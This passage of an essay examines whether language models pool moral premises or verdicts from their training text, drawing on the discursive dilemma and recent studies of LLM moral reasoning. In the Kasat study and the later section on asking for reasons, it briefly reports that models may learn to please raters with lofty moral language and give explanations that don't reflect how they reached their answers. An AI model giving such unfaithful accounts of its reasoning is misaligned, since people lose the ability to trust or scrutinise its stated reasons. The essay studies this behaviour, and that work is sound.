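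In another 2024 project, researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute had a chatbot interview people about how an AI system should respond to difficult personal questions, and what they would consider in choosing a response. The interviews produced short statements of values, and participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. The researchers combined these comparisons in a "moral graph". The method pools premises, along with people's views on which premise matters more in a particular context, which a list of principles leaves out. But majorities comparing values in pairs could in principle prefer one value to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, as Condorcet's voters did.

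A model learns both moral premises and verdicts from text that gives reasons along with a verdict, such as a judge's opinion or a thoughtful advice column. Much online writing gives only one or the other, so pretraining probably leaves a model with whole outlooks on some topics and unconnected opinions on others.

### What experiments have found

No published study appears to have tested whether a model pools premises or verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) suggest why in *Beyond Verdicts*, which reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with some reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers. Only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the justifications actually led to the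 verdicts.

They see List and Pettit's theorem as a reason not to treat pooled human judgments as the correct answers, because a population's collective judgments may be inconsistent. They would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it has adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. This standard suits questions on which reasonable people disagree, but it doesn't reveal whether a model pools premises or verdicts, because a model could meet it either way.

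Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate two tasks that evaluations often confuse. One is to predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgments j that a population π would give on a question q. The other is to produce a judgment on q and a valid derivation of it from the principles of a moral theory. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. Pooling verdicts could be enough for prediction, but a model that pools premises has to derive its judgments from those premises, which take the place of a theory. Kierans and colleagues found no benchmark that combines a shared vocabulary of moral norms, an evaluation of reasoning, and a test of whether a model notices which features of a case matter.

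*Agreement Is Not Alignment* is the study closest to the question. It uses 500 short items from an existing collection, 100 each on everyday morality, duties, justice, welfare and character. Three people from a pool of five annotated each item, as did seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88.9%, 88.7% and 88.3% of items.

The reasons matched less well. In one item, a person who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says they needn't because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified the case as morally wrong. The items about duties generally followed this pattern. In those items, the annotators cited keeping promises more than any other principle (26.9% of their choices), and the models cited it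 much less. In everyday cases, the leading models appealed to respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%).

A model would produce results like these if it had learned its verdicts from people and its reasons from somewhere else, if its reasons had changed in post-training, or if it read the categories differently. The annotators also differed a great deal among themselves. When they chose principles for the items about duties, the overlap between any two of them averaged 0.265, on a scale from 0 (no choices in common) to 1 (identical choices). The overlap between annotators and models was 0.235. On justice, two annotators chose the same reason 72.7% of the time, and an annotator and a model did so 64.8% of the time. The models' reasons therefore differ from people's, but by less than it might seem when compared with the 88% agreement on verdicts. That figure measures agreement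 with a majority, which is easier to match than one person's opinion.

A more basic problem is that the study didn't select items on which the premises the majority accepts would lead to a different verdict from the one it gives. The excuse fails whether stealing the car is irrelevant to the toll or just wrong. Items like this one can't show whether a model would follow the premises or the verdict if the two conflicted.

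Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for mismatches between the reasons a model gives and the choices it makes. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. Other models then sorted the responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of the responses fell into the two highest stages, compared with about 20% of adults.

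The models' reasons broadly matched their choices. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave lofty reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associated with lower stages of moral reasoning. They suggest that training to please raters teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. If so, a model might get its premises from one source and its verdicts from another.

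The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. One person may refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison and another out of respect for everyone's rights, so the refusal alone doesn't indicate a stage. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. It is difficult to rule out that the same language influenced the scoring models.

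Kilov and colleagues compared more directly how well models handle considerations and how well they draw conclusions. They had six models and a group of people identify the morally relevant features of 12 published scenarios, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach an overall judgment and say what further information they would want. Then 590 raters compared the responses in pairs. GPT-4o's responses did better than people's on every task except reaching a judgment. Llama 3.3 was the only model that did better than people at reaching a judgment, and it had no clear advantage in identifying, weighing or explaining the features. So a model that raters prefer to people at handling premises may not be one they prefer at reaching verdicts, and vice versa. The differences were modest, since GPT-4o's largest advantage corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons with a human response.

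When a further experiment hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying them. This is a particular problem for premise-based judgment, because a model can't reason from a consideration it hasn't identified.

Asking a model for its reasons also can't settle whether it pools premises or verdicts. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave fluent explanations that didn't reflect what had produced their answers. A model that reached its verdict by following popular opinion could still present that verdict as the conclusion of an argument from P and Q.

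Changing the facts of a case doesn't settle the question either. If the murderer already knows where the friend is, a premise-based model should stop permitting the lie, but so should a model that has learned people's verdicts, because those verdicts also depend on the facts. A more informative test would be to train a model to accept or reject P, without mentioning C, and see whether its verdict on C changes. Betz and Richardson's small models became less consistent after training on a single new statement, so their linked opinions didn't simply adjust to fit it.

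### Reasons and unanimous verdicts

If developers could choose which level to pool, the main argument for pooling premises would be that the model could then give reasons for its verdicts. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, report Pettit's view that voting on premises makes decisions easier to contest, because the reasons are public and open to question. Advice is easier to contest for the same reason. If a model permits the lie because P and Q are true, a user can object that the friend has already left, but if it forbids the lie because most writers do, the user has no premise to dispute.

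Having no agreed reasons can also be an advantage. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) describes a legislature that wants to protect a natural habitat. Its members might all support the policy, some for the habitat's beauty and others for its tourism or religious significance. If the legislature declared that it was protecting God's creation, it would offend atheists who supported the policy. A model that talks to people with many outlooks faces a similar choice between giving a reason that some will reject and giving none.

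Premise voting would even defeat a policy of protecting a habitat that every legislator wants to protect. Suppose the legislators fall into three equal groups, and each group accepts a different one of three possible reasons for protection. Each reason loses by two to one, so the legislature concludes that it has no reason to protect the habitat.

Premise voting can also commit a group to something that all its members reject, as in the workers' vote on the pay sacrifice. Requiring more than a simple majority doesn't remove this risk when there are many premises. Suppose a lie is permissible only if ten conditions hold, and a different tenth of the 100 authors rejects each condition. Every condition has 90% support, but nobody thinks the lie is permissible, because everyone rejects one of the conditions. A model that reasons from a long list of separately popular conditions could reach a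 verdict that no one shares. A model that pools verdicts can't go against a unanimous verdict, which is a strong reason to pool verdicts if the model's main purpose is to reflect people's considered conclusions.

### Accuracy

Many people also want a model's moral advice to be right, which is a different aim from reflecting opinion. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare how well the two rules reach the right answer, using the example of a university department that should give a lecturer tenure only if both their teaching and research are good enough. They assume that such an answer exists and that each voter judges each premise independently, with the same chance of being correct.

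In the case of the lie, suppose that P and Q are both true and each person has a 0.7 chance of judging each one correctly. A person must be right about both to reach the right verdict, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Voting on the verdict becomes less reliable as the group grows. By the binomial formula, a majority of 101 people would reach the right verdict only 42% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 only 26% of the time. But if the 101 people voted on each premise separately, the majority would almost never be wrong about either one.

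The comparison changes when the verdict is false, because people can then be right by luck. If only P is true, someone who rejects P and accepts Q is wrong about both premises but still correctly forbids the lie. The table gives each rule's chance of reaching the right verdict, again with a 0.7 chance of judging each premise correctly.

| Which premises are true | Premise voting, 3 people | Verdict voting, 3 people | Premise voting, 101 people | Verdict voting, 101 people |
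|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% | over 99.9% | 42% |
| Only one | 83% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, both rules are right about 81% of the time with three voters. With 101 voters, premise voting is almost always right and verdict voting is right about 85.5% of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that verdict voting does best when voters are few and not very competent and the premises are rarely true. But premise voting is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. Whenever a majority is right about both premises, a majority is also right about each one, but a majority can be right about each premise without a majority being right about both.

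The choice also depends on which errors matter more. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares the chance of wrongly accepting a verdict with the chance of wrongly rejecting it. If both errors are equally bad, premise voting is best for every odd-sized group whose members are better than chance. If wrongly accepting is worse, the best rule depends on the members' competence. With three people who are right about each premise 70% of the time, premise voting remains better until wrongly permitting the lie is more than about 2.3 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it. So someone who thinks a model should be very reluctant to excuse deception could prefer verdict voting in a small group, even on grounds of accuracy.

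Alabert and Farré also propose an intermediate rule. It accepts the verdict if more people accept both premises than reject P, and more accept both than reject Q. In the lying example, 34 accept both premises, 33 reject P and 33 reject Q, so this rule permits the lie by one vote.

These results assume that people judge premises better than verdicts, but sometimes they judge verdicts better. List imagines a space agency's board deciding whether a shuttle is safe when one of three parts is faulty. Each member has a 60% chance of sensing that something is wrong but can't tell which part is to blame, and so suspects each part with a probability of 20%. About 60% of a large board will vote that the shuttle is unsafe, but if the board votes on the parts, it will clear all three and approve the launch. Similarly, people may sometimes reliably see that a deal is exploitative without agreeing on whether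 the price, the pressure or the secrecy makes it so, and a model that pooled their views on each feature would approve the deal.

The argument from accuracy also requires that people's errors be largely independent. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that Condorcet's jury theorem, on which their comparison rests, still holds when opinion leaders have some influence, as long as it isn't overwhelming. But essays that all repeat Kant's argument about the murderer aren't independent judgments. Accuracy may also mean less for P, since sceptics doubt that it has a right answer, than for Q, which largely depends on what the murderer would do next.

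### Whose premises count as premises

Choosing between the rules assumes that people agree on which statements are premises, but List and Pettit warn that one person's conclusion can be another's premise. Suppose the 33 authors who accept only P are certain that lying is wrong, and infer that the lie would fail to prevent the wrong. They reject Q because they reject C. If we count their opinions of Q as 33 separate judgments about what the murderer would do, we treat a conclusion as evidence, and premise voting loses much of its advantage in accuracy.

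Training text rarely shows which judgment a writer reached first. An essay may present its premises before its conclusion even though the writer started with the conclusion and then looked for arguments. A model trained only on finished essays could reproduce the order of the arguments perfectly and still have no information about the order in which the writers reached their judgments.
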